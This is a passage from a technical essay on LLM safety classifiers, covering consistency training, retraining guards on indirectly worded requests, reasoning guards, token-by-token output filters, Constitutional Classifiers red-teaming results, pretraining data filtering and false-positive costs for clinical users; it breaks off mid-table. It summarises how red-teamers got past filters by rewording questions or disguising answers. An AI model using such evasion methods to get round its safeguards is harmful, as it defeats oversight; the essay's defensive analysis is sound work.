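Counterfactual pairs need labels. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Cristina Pinneri and Christos Louizos of Qualcomm AI Research tried to train guards that check answers without using labels. They required only that a guard give the same score to different wordings of the same answer. One guard they examined had given two polite refusals safety scores of 0.98 and 0.41.

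They started from answers to prompts in ToxiGen, a hate-speech dataset. A small language model, Qwen 1.5 4B, paraphrased each answer and then judged which paraphrases had kept the meaning. If the guard gives the n paraphrases safety scores p₁ to pₙ, training minimises their average distance from a common target p̂:

L = (1/n) Σᵢ |pᵢ − p̂|

This formula doesn't include the true label, and a guard that scored every text 0.9 would have a loss of zero. How the developer chooses the target therefore matters a lot.

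Suppose five versions of a harmful answer get safety scores of 0.20, 0.20, 0.30, 0.90 and 0.95. Their average is 0.51, so with a cut-off of 0.5, training the guard toward the average would teach it to call all five safe. Pinneri and Louizos instead use a "skew-aware" target. They convert the scores to log-odds and check whether a few unusual scores stretch the distribution upward or downward. If the distribution stretches upward, the target is around the 25th percentile, which is 0.20 in this example. If it stretches downward, the target is around the 75th percentile, and if it is symmetrical, around the 40th.

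Averaging often produced the most consistent guards, but apparently by pushing scores toward "safe". In the three larger guards, it lowered accuracy on BeaverTails, a set of human-labeled answers, by about 0.7% of its starting value, while the skew-aware target raised it by about 2.8%. The table shows the skew-aware results for all six guards. A flip means at least one paraphrase of an answer got a different verdict from the original.

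| Guard | Flips before | Flips after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 44.5% | 24.7% | 72.5% | 74.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 50.9% | 18.2% | 68.7% | 72.0% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 27.9% | 9.1% | 80.8% | 82.9% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 28.4% | 15.2% | 79.9% | 79.8% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 29.8% | 15.7% | 47.7% | 49.1% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 35.0% | 6.5% | 48.0% | 49.1% |

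The flip rates overstate how often a guard changes its verdict on an ordinary answer. They give equal weight to answers that the guard first rated clearly unsafe, ambiguous and clearly safe, and fewer than 1% of the clearly safe answers flipped even before training. A low flip rate also doesn't mean that a guard is accurate, since ShieldGemma 2B flipped least after training but was wrong about half the time.

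A harder test used four styles absent from training: Shakespearean English, legal language, melodrama and pirate talk. Flips on clearly unsafe answers fell in all six guards after training. Flips on clearly safe answers, in which a guard rejects a harmless answer after a change of style, rose in three guards. They went from 6.5% to 10.0% in Llama Guard 3 8B, from 13.3% to 17.0% in the 1B version and from 18.9% to 26.9% in Granite Guardian 8B. Clinicians would face this second kind of error. Each guard's own scores determine which answers count as clearly safe, so the figures before and after training may cover somewhat different answers. Legal language is the closest of the four styles to a professional register, but the paper doesn't report it separately.

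The method also assumes that a paraphrase should have the same safety label as the original. When Pinneri and Louizos checked their judge against human ratings, only 64% of the pairs it accepted were close enough in meaning by their working standard. A strict confidence cut-off raised this to 92%, but the judge then found fewer than 7% of the true matches. One published example treats "Prevent any unauthorized access" as a paraphrase of "Don't let anyone in". Training lowered Llama Guard 3 8B's safety score for the formal version from 0.90 to 0.44, so the model then classified an ordinary security instruction as unsafe.

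Consistency training can also reinforce a guard's mistakes. If a guard wrongly accepts most versions of a harmful answer, the few low scores skew the distribution downward and the target moves toward "safe". Training then pulls the correct verdicts toward the wrong ones. A guard that already misses most harmful clinical text might get worse this way.

### Retraining on direct and indirect requests

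Karne retrained Qwen3Guard, one of the guards that had missed many indirect requests, on labelled data. Karne used 450 of the 647 harmful requests for training and the other 197 for testing. After each run, Karne reset the threshold so that the guard flagged 1% of ordinary prompts.

The table gives averages over three runs. The first column of figures covers 105 test requests that the protected model answered in indirect form. The last two columns show average recall, first on 24 outside collections of harmful prompts and then on the persuasive ones among them, which include appeals to experts and evidence.

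| Training data | Recall, indirect | False positives, indirect harmless text | False positives, XSTest | Recall, outside | Recall, persuasive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original guard) | 24% | 0.6% | 0.4% | 44% | 8% |
| Harmful originals, ordinary harmless prompts | 42% | 0.2% | 13.7% | 46% | 12% |
| The same plus OR-Bench | 4% | 0.0% | 9.6% | 33% | 0% |
| Harmful rewrites, ordinary harmless prompts | 98% | 16.1% | 11.2% | 64% | 58% |
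| Harmful and harmless rewrites | 89% | 1.1% | 9.4% | 55% | 36% |
| The same plus OR-Bench | 91% | 2.1% | 8.3% | 44% | 4% |
| Harmful and harmless rewrites, matched negatives, distillation | 88% | 1.1% | 4.8% | 52% | 23% |

Training on indirect, direct and blunt versions of the harmful requests raised recall on the indirect ones to 98%. But almost all the indirect wording in the training data was in harmful texts, and the guard flagged 16.1% of harmless indirect prompts. Karne then rewrote 450 harmless prompts in indirect, direct and blunt versions. With these added to the training data, the false positive rate on indirect text fell to 1.1%, and recall was 89%.

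Developers often try to reduce false positives by adding hard negatives, which are safe prompts that resemble harmful ones. Karne added 1,350 from OR-Bench, a large set of harmless prompts that models tend to refuse. Training on these together with the original harmful requests cut the guard's recall on indirect requests from 42% to 4%. OR-Bench prompts address sensitive subjects indirectly and are labeled safe, so the guard learned to classify indirectly worded requests as safe even when they were harmful.

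Adding OR-Bench to the full set of rewrites left recall on the test requests at 91% but cut recall on persuasive prompts from 36% to 4%. A developer who tested only on rewrites like those in the training data would have missed the drop.

The retrained guards also became more sensitive to alarming words. The original guard flagged 0.4% of XSTest's safe prompts, and the version trained on harmful and harmless rewrites flagged 9.4%. A version trained on the harmful originals alone flagged 13.7%, so the rewrites did not cause the increase. The cause was the harmless training prompts, which contained few words like "kill", so those words appeared almost only in prompts labeled harmful.

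Karne therefore added matched negatives, 450 safe requests that contain such words, each written at all three levels of directness. This lowered the XSTest rate to 6.8%. Increasing the number to 1,500 gave no further benefit. When matched negatives replaced all the ordinary harmless prompts, recall on indirect requests fell to 40%. The resulting guard gave very high scores to so many ordinary prompts that only an extreme threshold could hold false positives to 1%.

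A distillation term then brought the XSTest rate down to 4.8%. For each harmless training text, the loss became

loss = −log s(safe) + w Σₖ sₖ (log sₖ − log tₖ)

Here, s is the retrained guard's probability for each possible verdict k, t is the original guard's probability, and w is a weight. The second term is zero when s and t are equal and grows as they diverge, so it discourages changes on harmless text. It would help less with a guard that already blocks harmless clinical questions, because it would tend to preserve those errors too. XSTest has only 250 safe prompts, and the 95% intervals for the 9.4% and 4.8% rates overlap, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

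Karne's threshold tests allow a comparison between retraining the guard and an easier remedy, loosening the original guard's threshold. The retrained guard below is the one trained with matched negatives and distillation.

| Guard | False positives, ordinary prompts | Recall, indirect | False positives, XSTest | Recall, outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1% | 24% | 0.4% | 44% |
| Original | 2% | 45% | 1.6% | 53% |
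| Original | 10% | 68% | 11.2% | 65% |
| Retrained | 1% | 88% | 4.8% | 52% |

Retraining clearly improved recall on indirect requests. The original guard would have had lower recall on them even at a 10% false positive rate. Retraining helped little on the outside collections, where the original guard reached the same recall at a 2% false positive rate. At that setting, it also made a third as many errors on XSTest as the retrained guard. A general chatbot would benefit from the retrained guard, which would halve its false positives on ordinary prompts. A hospital, where alarming words are routine, might do better with the original guard and a looser threshold.

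The same pattern was stronger in Llama Guard 3. Training on harmful rewrites alone raised its recall on indirect requests from 5% to 99%, but its false-positive rate on indirect harmless text reached 38%. Adding harmless rewrites cut that rate to 1.3%. Its false-positive rate on XSTest was then 30%, and training with matched negatives and distillation lowered it only to 13%.

### Guards that reason before the verdict

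A guard can also write an analysis of the request before giving a verdict. In *Reflect-Guard*, Lin, You and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o-mini write short analyses of 1,000 labelled prompts, pointing out disguises such as role-play or fictional settings. They then trained Llama Guard 3 8B to write an analysis before each verdict. Reflect-Guard is unrelated to Reflex-Guard, the embedding classifier. The test set had 754 harmful and 945 harmless prompts. The false positive rates below are calculated from the published precision and recall.

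| Version | Accuracy | Recall | Recall, disguised requests | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original guard | 82.5% | 66.3% | 51.3% | 4.7% |
| Instructed to analyse, no training | 81.9% | 65.1% | 48.7% | 4.8% |
| Trained on labels only | 87.7% | 85.3% | 84.5% | 10.3% |
| Trained on labels and analyses | 85.6% | 86.3% | 92.1% | 15.0% |

Ordinary training on labels produced most of the gain and the highest accuracy. Adding the analyses raised recall on disguised requests by another 7.6 percentage points but increased false positives by about half. Lin and colleagues count 34 false positives for the original guard and 142 for the full system, although the original guard's published precision implies about 44.

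They argue that the analyses did more than loosen the threshold. Recall was higher on disguised requests than with training on labels alone, but lower on undisguised ones. This suggests that the guard learned to react to the disguise itself, which harmless requests can share. All the added false positives had such framing, including a prompt that asked an "editor" to review a controversial academic article. When the guard missed a harmful request, its analysis typically described the intent as educational or benign, so educational framing led to both kinds of error. The results come from a single training run.

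*Reasoning's Razor* shows how reasoning can hurt a filter with a strict threshold. The researchers trained Llama 3 8B as a safety classifier and ran it with and without reasoning. At a 1% false positive rate, the classifier caught 40.0% of harmful texts without reasoning and 13.8% with it. Reasoning pushed most scores close to 0 or 1, even when the classification was wrong. In one case, the probability that a safe prompt was unsafe rose from 9% to 99% as the reasoning continued. A threshold strict enough to exclude such an error also excludes many correct detections. Combining the scores from both modes recovered much of the advantage of each.

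An operator could in principle write a policy that tells gpt-oss-safeguard to ignore register. Karne tried two policies, one based on Llama Guard's harm categories and the other on WildGuard's. Of the 344 requests that the model answered only when they were worded more softly, the guard let through 153 under the first policy and 172 under the second. Neither policy was written for clinical language, so these results don't show how well such a policy would work. Under the first policy, the guard also had the highest false positive rate on XSTest of the four original guards, 4.0%.

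Reasoning also takes time. Reflect-Guard generates 50 to 100 extra tokens for each prompt. Lin and colleagues call this negligible, but a user has to wait for those tokens if the system withholds its answer until the guard finishes.

*Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) proposes another method that adds computation at the time of use. The method edits a text to vary the suspected shortcut and combines the model's predictions for the different versions. For clinical wording, a filter might score a plain and a clinical version of each request. This requires no retraining, but the operator must know the shortcut in advance and have an accurate editor. An editor that simplified a question about doses could easily change its meaning.

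### A training set for clinical language

Karne suggests adapting a guard to a particular service by rewriting the harmful and harmless requests the service receives. The rewrites in the experiment varied how directly the request was worded. Rewrites for clinical language would have to vary register and keep directness fixed.

Each subject would therefore need the four kinds of text described earlier, harmful and harmless requests in both plain and clinical wording. These have to be balanced within each subject as well as overall. If all the clinical texts about antibiotics were harmless and all those about opioids were harmful, the totals could balance, but the guard could still learn to treat clinical wording about opioids as a sign of harm.

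Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*, have already assembled part of the harmful half of the training data. Their collection contains 1,100 high-risk medical queries with clinical, educational or technical framing. Language models drafted the queries, and people removed implausible ones and rewrote the rest. If a developer combined these queries with ordinary harmless chat, clinical wording would appear almost only under the harmful label, and the guard would probably learn to treat it as a sign of harm. Li and colleagues also removed queries that were too explicit, so the collection would need more direct versions to separate the effect of register from that of directness.

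The harmless texts should match the harmful ones in length and form, because a guard could otherwise learn the format instead of the content. Questions that clinicians and students actually ask would be a better source than medical examination questions, which are convenient but tend to be long case descriptions.

Specialists would have to write many of the texts, because the model that produced Karne's rewrites refused some requests, mostly about biology. They would also have to check all the labels, because the automatic judge in *Guarding the Meaning* was too unreliable to confirm that a technical version is a request for the same thing as the original. A pharmacist or toxicologist should judge what help a full answer would give. At least two specialists should label each text independently, and any texts they disagree on should form a separate test group. Requests whose label depends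 entirely on who is asking don't belong in the training data, because the same words would appear under both labels.

The set would also need ordinary harmless text, since Karne's guard did badly without it. That text should resemble the traffic used to set the threshold. In an earlier version of the experiment, Karne took harmless training prompts from a different source, and the guard trained on the original harmful requests did worse than the untouched guard.

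Training on medical text can make a model less safe. In Li and colleagues' tests of chat models, Llama 3.1 8B gave unsafe answers to 1.6% of the queries, while a version adapted to medicine did so for 61.2%. Another medical version of the same model did so for only 4.8%, so the damage is avoidable. These models were not guards, but the result is a reason to retest a guard on general harmful requests after training it on clinical ones.

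A few hundred subjects might be enough for training, judging by Karne's 450 requests. The test set has to be large enough to measure low error rates. If a guard flags none of n harmless texts, the 95% upper limit on its false positive rate is about 3/n, so showing a rate below 1% requires at least 300 harmless clinical texts, and more if the guard flags any of them.

The main comparison would involve four guards: the original, one trained only on the plain texts, one trained on the plain texts and the harmful clinical texts, and one trained on all four kinds. Each guard's threshold should be set to give the same false positive rate on harmless clinical texts kept out of training. If the guard trained on all four kinds catches more harmful clinical requests than the others, balancing the register has helped. Testing the guards on laboratory language that none saw in training would show whether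 they had learned to disregard register in general or had only become familiar with clinical prose.

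## Checking the answer or the document instead of the request

Even a filter that ignored wording would have trouble judging a request that contains too little information. A short question about a toxin might lead to textbook pharmacology or to working instructions, and the model's answer shows which. An answer that helps someone do harm has to contain specific materials, quantities or steps, whether it is written in clinical language or slang.

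Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic used this property to grade attacks on their filters in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). For each test question, a language model listed the details that a full harmful answer would contain, and a grading model counted how many of them an answer supplied. In one published example, the grader matched a French answer to the English list.

The researchers also tested an output filter on a sample of prompts from people paid to attack the system. Without filters, the model gave harmful answers to about 14% of them. An input filter reduced this to 2%, and adding an output filter reduced it to 0.5%, so the output filter stopped about three-quarters of the attacks that the input filter had missed.

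Attackers can disguise answers as well as requests, but the disguise tends to make the answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues tested two such disguises on graduate-level science questions, and Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one and 32.3% with the other. The gap suggests that attackers could find other disguises that reduce accuracy less.

It is harder to tell background knowledge from usable help. The most successful attackers in Sharma and colleagues' test mostly exploited the grading by rewording the questions to look harmless or by getting very long answers full of technical detail. The graders sometimes mistook general information for instructions. An output filter has to make the same distinction, so a long, detailed answer to a pharmacology student may also be hard to classify.

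### Scoring an answer while the model writes it

An output filter could wait for the complete answer, but users expect to see text as the model produces it. Sharma and colleagues' filter therefore gives a new score after every token. It is a language model with an extra output layer that estimates, from the tokens so far, the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate passes the threshold, the system stops the answer. The filter learns by minimising

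L = λ · L_text + Σₜ BCE(y, pₜ)

The label y is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a harmless one, and pₜ is the estimate of y after t tokens. BCE (binary cross-entropy) is a penalty that grows as pₜ moves away from y. The first term, with weight λ, helps preserve the model's ability to predict ordinary text.

The formula gives every part of an answer the label of the whole. Many harmful answers open with harmless background, and a lecture on the same subject may open in the same way. As Cunningham and colleagues point out, this kind of training pushes the estimate for a shared opening toward 0.5. They reduced the problem in their activation probe by weighting the penalty at each token:

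wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ) / Σₖ exp(z̄ₖ)

The score z̄ₜ is the average of the probe's last 16 raw scores, which are positive for harmful text and negative for harmless text. If z̄ₜ is −3 in a harmless opening and +3 in the harmful part that follows, a token in the harmful part gets about 400 times the weight of a token in the opening. The probe can then rate the opening as harmless with almost no penalty. In a harmless answer, the same weighting heavily penalises a confident false alarm.

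Averaging also protects answers that contain an isolated alarming word. If one token scores +8 and the 15 before it each score −4, the average is −3.25, or a probability of about 4%. A whole paragraph of toxicology could still raise the average, so specialist texts get less protection than passing mentions.

A filter of this kind may also act too late. Sharma and colleagues tested theirs on 10,000 answers to attacks, and the system blocked 96.7% of them. For each answer that the output filter blocked, they then kept only the text up to the point where the filter would have stopped it. A language model classified 117 of these shortened answers, or 1.17% of all the attacks, as containing harmful information. In a separate test with human attackers, a software error let through up to 128 more tokens after the filter flagged an answer.

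The filter that used an extra layer to score every token was less accurate on answers than one that gave its verdict in words. Sharma and colleagues still chose the extra layer because it made streaming simpler.

### From written rules to training examples

The "constitution" these filters are named for is a list of written rules. One part describes harmful content, such as acquiring or producing restricted chemicals, and another harmless content, such as explaining common medicines or high-school chemistry. A language model without safety training writes requests for each category, then harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removes accidental refusals. The developers then translate, paraphrase and otherwise transform the texts while keeping their meaning, and train the filters on the results.

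Adding the harmless rules to the harmful ones raised the share of attacks that the filters caught by more than 40% at the same false positive limit. The harmless rules cover harmless chemistry, harmless text on other subjects, and harmful text on other subjects, such as fraud. The last group trains a chemical-weapons filter to detect that particular danger instead of a generally suspicious tone. Performance fell when the researchers left out any of the three groups.

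When an early version of the classifier blocked too much text on a harmless subject, the researchers could add that subject to the rules and retrain. This is a practical way to protect clinical language, but only if someone writes the necessary rules. The published chemistry list has dozens of harmless entries, including cosmetics, fireworks and laboratory safety, but none for treating poisoning or for graduate-level organic chemistry.

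### The results on technical text

People spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to find a single method that would get detailed answers to ten questions about weapons of mass destruction. Nobody succeeded, but the filters they tested also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai. An improved version for the same subjects refused about 1.74%. The often-quoted 0.38% figure is for a narrower filter that covers only chemical weapons, which the human attackers never tested. That filter raised the share of automated attacks blocked from 14% to 95% and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

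Sharma and colleagues also tried the narrower filter on several kinds of chemistry text.

| Text | Blocked |
|---|---|
| 5,000 conversations from Claude.ai | 0.38%, beyond the model's own refusals |
| Chemistry questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test | 1.50% |
| 1,000 real conversations about chemistry | 3.4%, beyond the model's own refusals |
| Chemistry questions from GPQA, a graduate-level test | 26.05% |

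The filter blocked chemistry conversations about nine times as often as general ones, and graduate-level GPQA questions about 17 times as often as MMLU questions. It may have been right to block some of the chemistry conversations, because the researchers used a prompt that selected them only for being about chemistry. Correct blocks are less likely to explain the GPQA figure, since those are examination questions.

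Sharma and colleagues attribute the GPQA result to the filter's limited understanding of advanced chemistry. Their evidence is that larger classifiers generally flagged fewer of these questions. But they set each classifier to catch only 20% of attacks, so the comparison doesn't show how large a classifier would have to be to allow graduate chemistry questions and still catch enough attacks to be useful.

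Anthropic has also built a filter for conversations about nuclear weapons. It was 96% accurate in testing, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025). It is hard to tell from that figure alone how often the filter would wrongly flag physicists and engineers. If it were wrong about 4% of both harmful and harmless conversations, and one in 10,000 were harmful, it would flag about 400 harmless conversations for each harmful one.

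### Filters that cover the request and the answer together

A filter that checks only the answer can miss a disguise explained in the request, such as harmless substitutes for sensitive words. An input filter can miss a request whose parts the model puts together only in its answer. Cunningham and colleagues found both weaknesses in the 2025 design and replaced its two filters with the exchange classifier described earlier, which scores the answer together with the request. Their existing input filter worked well in this role without special training.

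To reduce the cost, they added the small first filter mentioned earlier and then replaced it with an activation probe, which sent about 5.5% of traffic on to a text classifier. For that traffic, the final score combines the two:

z = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier

The table compares the four systems. An attack counts as a serious weakness if it drew answers to more than five of eight test questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

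| System | Computing cost | Serious weaknesses found | Per million attempts | User traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small filter, then main filter | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

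The reduction in cost is large and clear, but the gain in protection is less certain because it is based on only a few discovered weaknesses. With one weakness found in 198,000 attempts, the 95% range for the true rate extends to about 28 per million, which is higher than the rate for the oldest system. However, attackers of the last two systems had practice questions and larger rewards, which should have made weaknesses easier to find. No one in the paid programme found a method that got either system to answer all eight questions. Experts outside the programme did find such methods for the third system, using automated tools and considerable effort.

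Cunningham and colleagues compare the newest system's 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% from 2025. Their own version of the older design refused 0.073%, so most of the drop probably came from other changes, such as a stricter limit on false positives. The newest system refused slightly more traffic than the two before it.

Combining a probe with a text classifier worked better in Cunningham and colleagues' tests than in Karne's, where most pairs of filters tended to miss the same requests. Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe's scores agreed less with a text classifier's scores than two text classifiers' scores agreed with each other. One possible reason is that their probe also checks the answer, whose details may register as harmful inside the model even when an indirect request does not. Neither study tested this explanation.

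Cunningham and colleagues give no results for clinical or educational text. They say that the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the text classifiers did, but not how many more. This is a concern because the probe contributes more than half of the final score. As with Fable 5's launch filter, the refusal rate could be low across all traffic but much higher for clinical messages.

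### Removing documents before training

A developer can also filter a model's training data to try to keep dangerous details out of its answers. The filter then classifies documents instead of conversations. Most documents that could teach someone about dangerous biology are research papers, textbooks and lectures, and so are most of the harmless documents on neighbouring subjects. Technical wording is therefore little help in deciding which to remove.

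In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on data filtered to remove dual-use biology. They first checked each document for specialist terms that a language model had extracted from papers on the subject. About 92% of documents contained fewer than two of the terms and passed without further checks. ModernBERT, a small classifier, scored the rest. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

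The labels came mainly from WMDP, a set of test questions about dual-use knowledge that comes with two collections of papers: 24,453 on the subjects of the biology questions and 66,360 on general biology. Because both contain research papers, the classifier could not simply learn that academic prose is dangerous. But keyword filtering had kept biosecurity subjects out of the general collection. This probably removed many harmless papers about dangerous pathogens, which are the examples a classifier most needs.

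To cover other kinds of writing, O'Brien and colleagues had a language model rewrite papers as lectures, examinations and articles. The classifier's training set contained 45,801 rewrites labelled harmful and 18,575 labelled harmless. Rewrites made up about 4.8 times as large a share of the harmful texts as of the harmless ones. By the formula for shortcut learning given earlier, the classifier could have learned to treat an educational style as a sign of harm. O'Brien and colleagues also added about 75,000 web documents labelled by a larger language model, most of them as harmless, which should weaken any such shortcut.

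Those web documents also give a rough estimate of the word list's precision, the share of flagged texts that are really harmful. All 75,000 contained enough listed terms to reach the second stage, but the language model labelled only about 11% of them as dual-use biology. If the model's labels are right and the sample is typical, a filter that used the word list alone would remove about eight harmless documents for every harmful one.

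The classifier reduces this loss by an amount that depends on its threshold. In the final stage of training, which uses more specialised and instructional text, the word list alone removed 9.36% of documents. Adding the classifier cut this to 4.96% with a threshold of 0.0105 and to 2.02% with a threshold of 0.5. About 59% of the documents removed at the lower threshold scored below 0.5, meaning the classifier rated them more likely harmless than harmful. O'Brien and colleagues chose to remove too much rather than too little.

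The table shows what this did to the trained models. Guessing would score about 25% on each test of dual-use biology.

| Filter | Dual-use biology, multiple choice | Dual-use biology, options not shown | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Word list alone | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Word list, with the classifier added in the final stage | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |

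Both filters removed much of the targeted knowledge, and the classifier prevented nearly all of the small loss in general knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues also tested harmless biology with high-school and college questions, but left out virology and medical genomics because these overlap too much with the dangerous material. Excluding them is reasonable in a test of unrelated knowledge, but it leaves untested the subjects in which doctors and researchers would be most likely to notice a loss.

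The researchers also tried to undo the filtering by training the filtered models further on 300 million tokens of dual-use biology, but this did not restore the knowledge to the level of the unfiltered model. However, the filtered models answered well when the prompt included the relevant research abstract, so filtering does less to protect a model that can search the web.

### When a good test score does not carry over

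In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) describe a similar experiment at Anthropic that covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They tested their classifiers on answers written by language models. One model answered harmless chemistry and biology questions, and a version without safety training answered questions from WMDP. Both sets of answers were technical, so register did little to distinguish them. The best classifier, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written rules, reached an F1 score of 0.96. A much smaller model trained on labelled examples reached 0.94.

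The F1 score combines precision P and recall R:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A score of 0.94 could mean that precision and recall are both 94%, or that recall is 100% and precision only 89%. Chen and colleagues don't report the two separately, but they did check samples of the real documents that their classifier flagged and found that these matched the content they wanted to remove.

Sonnet was too expensive to run on all the training data, so the researchers tried it as a second stage after the small model. Models trained on the resulting data did slightly better on the dangerous questions than models trained on unfiltered data, so the classifier with the top test score had made the filter useless. Chen and colleagues suspect that real documents differ too much from the synthetic ones in the test. A guard that does well on machine-written clinical requests could fail on real ones for the same reason.

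With the small model alone, accuracy on the dangerous questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would give 25%, so this removed a third of the above-chance accuracy. Accuracy on harmless chemistry and biology did not drop significantly at that threshold, though these subjects suffered most when the filter was too aggressive.

Both experiments removed whole documents, so a paper with one dangerous paragraph lost its harmless pages too. Researchers from Anthropic and Stanford have since tried filtering single tokens, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, according to a summary of *Shaping Capabilities with Token-Level Data Filtering* by the education site DAIR.AI. In models with 1.8 billion parameters, the method slowed the learning of medicine about 7,000-fold, measured in computation, while preserving knowledge of related fields. If the result holds up, a developer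 could remove a narrow subject with less damage to related ones. The result also shows how thoroughly a filter with the wrong target could remove medical knowledge.

### The cost of a false positive in each setting

*Deep Ignorance*'s word list removed 8.4% of documents in the main stage of training, about 170 times the share of traffic that Anthropic's newest conversation filter refuses. The model still lost less than two percentage points on MMLU, whereas a chatbot that blocked 8% of all conversations would be hard to sell. Wrongly removing a document may do almost no harm, because the model can learn the same facts from other documents, but a wrongly blocked answer affects a particular person who needed it.

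The chance that a filter removes every document containing a harmless fact depends on whether its errors are independent. Suppose the fact appears in ten documents. If the filter has an independent 5% chance of wrongly removing each one, the chance of losing all ten is about one in ten trillion. If it misjudges the whole subject and has a 90% chance of removing each one, the chance of losing all ten is about 35%. Filters that react to specialist terms tend to misjudge whole subjects, because documents on one subject share the same terms.

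Such a loss is also harder to notice and to repair. A doctor who gets a refusal knows to look elsewhere, but a model with a gap in its training may give a wrong answer without warning. The operator of a conversation filter can change the threshold or retrain the filter, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 in August. A developer who has removed too much virology from the training data has to retrain the model or supply the missing texts when someone asks. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider could supply those texts for trusted users only.

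## What a filter can decide when the text does not reveal the purpose

Because nearly all requests to a chatbot are harmless, even a filter with a low false positive rate can have low precision, the share of flagged texts that are harmful. If p is the share of all requests that are harmful, R the filter's recall and F its false positive rate, then

precision = pR / (pR + (1 − p)F)

If 100 of 1,000,000 requests are harmful, a filter with 40% recall and a 1% false positive rate catches 40 of them and also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless requests. Its precision is 40/10,039, or about 0.4%, which means about 250 false alarms for every harmful request it catches.

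Better recall would hardly improve precision. A filter that caught all 100 harmful requests at the same false positive rate would have a precision of 1%. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.05%, roughly the share of traffic that Anthropic's newest conversation filter refuses, would raise precision to about 7% with recall still at 40%. The false positive rate would have to fall to 0.004% for half of the flags to be correct.

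The harm from low precision depends on what happens after a flag, so low precision alone isn't a reason to switch a filter off. If a weaker model answers the flagged requests, 250 innocent people get a somewhat worse answer for each harmful request the filter catches. Banning those people or reporting them to the authorities would be much harder to defend.

False alarms also fall unevenly. Suppose clinical users send 5% of the requests and the filter wrongly flags 10% of their harmless ones. The overall rate can still be 1%, provided the rate for everyone else is about 0.53%:

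0.05 × 10% + 0.95 × 0.53% ≈ 1%

Clinical users then send 5% of requests but get half of the false alarms. If the errors were independent, a clinician who sent 20 requests in a day would have an 88% chance of at least one wrong block, compared with about 10% for any other user who sent 20. An operator who looked only at the 1% average would not see this difference.

### The same words from different people

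A better filter could remove many but not all of these errors. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it acknowledged that the kinds of queries biologists and security professionals make can be beneficial or harmful depending on who sends them.

Suppose 1,000 people send exactly the same question about how a virus evades the immune system, and one of them has a harmful purpose. A filter that receives only the question has the same information all 1,000 times. It can flag every copy, for a recall and a false positive rate of 100%, or none, for 0% on both. If it flags a random 30% of the copies, both rates will average 30%. A larger model or more training data can't help, because the copies don't differ. The most that any filter could learn from a text x is

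q(x) = P(harmful purpose | x)

which is the share of people sending x who have a harmful purpose, here one in 1,000.

The filter can then use the earlier rule for comparing losses to choose between answering and blocking, with q as the probability of harm. If H is the loss that a block would prevent (rL in that rule) and B is again the loss from blocking a harmless sender, the average loss is qH from answering and (1 − q)B from blocking.

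Some services have a third option, such as Fable 5's fallback to a less capable model. Suppose the weaker model's answer helps a harmful sender cause a tenth of the loss, and a harmless sender loses a fifth as much as they would from a block. The fallback's expected loss is then 0.1qH + 0.2(1 − q)B. The table compares the three options when H is 1,000 times B, with all losses in units of B.

| Share of senders with a harmful purpose | Answer | Weaker answer | Block |
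|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | **0.10** | 0.21 | 1.00 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.00 | **0.30** | 1.00 |
| 1 in 50 | 20.00 | 2.20 | **0.98** |

These invented numbers illustrate why a fallback can be the best choice for questions in the middle range, and how much information about the sender is worth. At one in 1,000, even the best decision has an expected loss of 0.30 per request, and only information from outside the text can reduce that. A perfect check on a virologist who sends 1,000 such questions a year would be worth up to 300 times the loss from one wrong block. For a person who asks once, almost no check would be worthwhile.

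### Errors that a better filter could avoid

Many of the errors in earlier sections were not caused by this limit. A filter that confuses a pharmacist's dosing question with a request for help with a weapon fails to use information in the text. Fable 5's refusals of rare-disease cases were also avoidable in principle, because a list of a patient's symptoms gives an attacker little help.

When a filter wrongly blocks a message, the operator can show the text to several specialists without any information about the sender. If they agree that anyone should get an answer, a better filter could avoid the error. If they say it depends on who is asking, no filter can make that decision from the text alone. BioTIER's specialists put at least 27% of that test's questions in this second group, because they would open them only to verified scientists. The share in ordinary traffic must be far lower,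 since BioTIER concentrates on dangerous biology.

People can of course state their purpose, which makes the texts different again. The value of such a statement depends on how often each group makes it:

odds of harm after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence | harmful purpose) / P(evidence | harmless purpose)

If people with harmful purposes claim to be nurses as often as everyone else does, the claim should not change a filter's estimate of whether a request is harmful. Anyone can type such a claim, so the two rates will move closer together once people learn that it works. Evidence that is hard to fake will remain more useful.

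### Anthropic's five biology cases

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes five cases in which biologists used Claude for work that could also support weapons development. All of the biologists had bypassed Anthropic's regional restrictions. Anthropic describes them as working scientists, withholds the names of their institutions and countries, and does not claim that any of them intended harm.

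| Work | Possible uses | What the filter did |
|---|---|---|
| Grant proposal on making the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity | Vaccines and treatments, or a more dangerous virus | Blocked the request |
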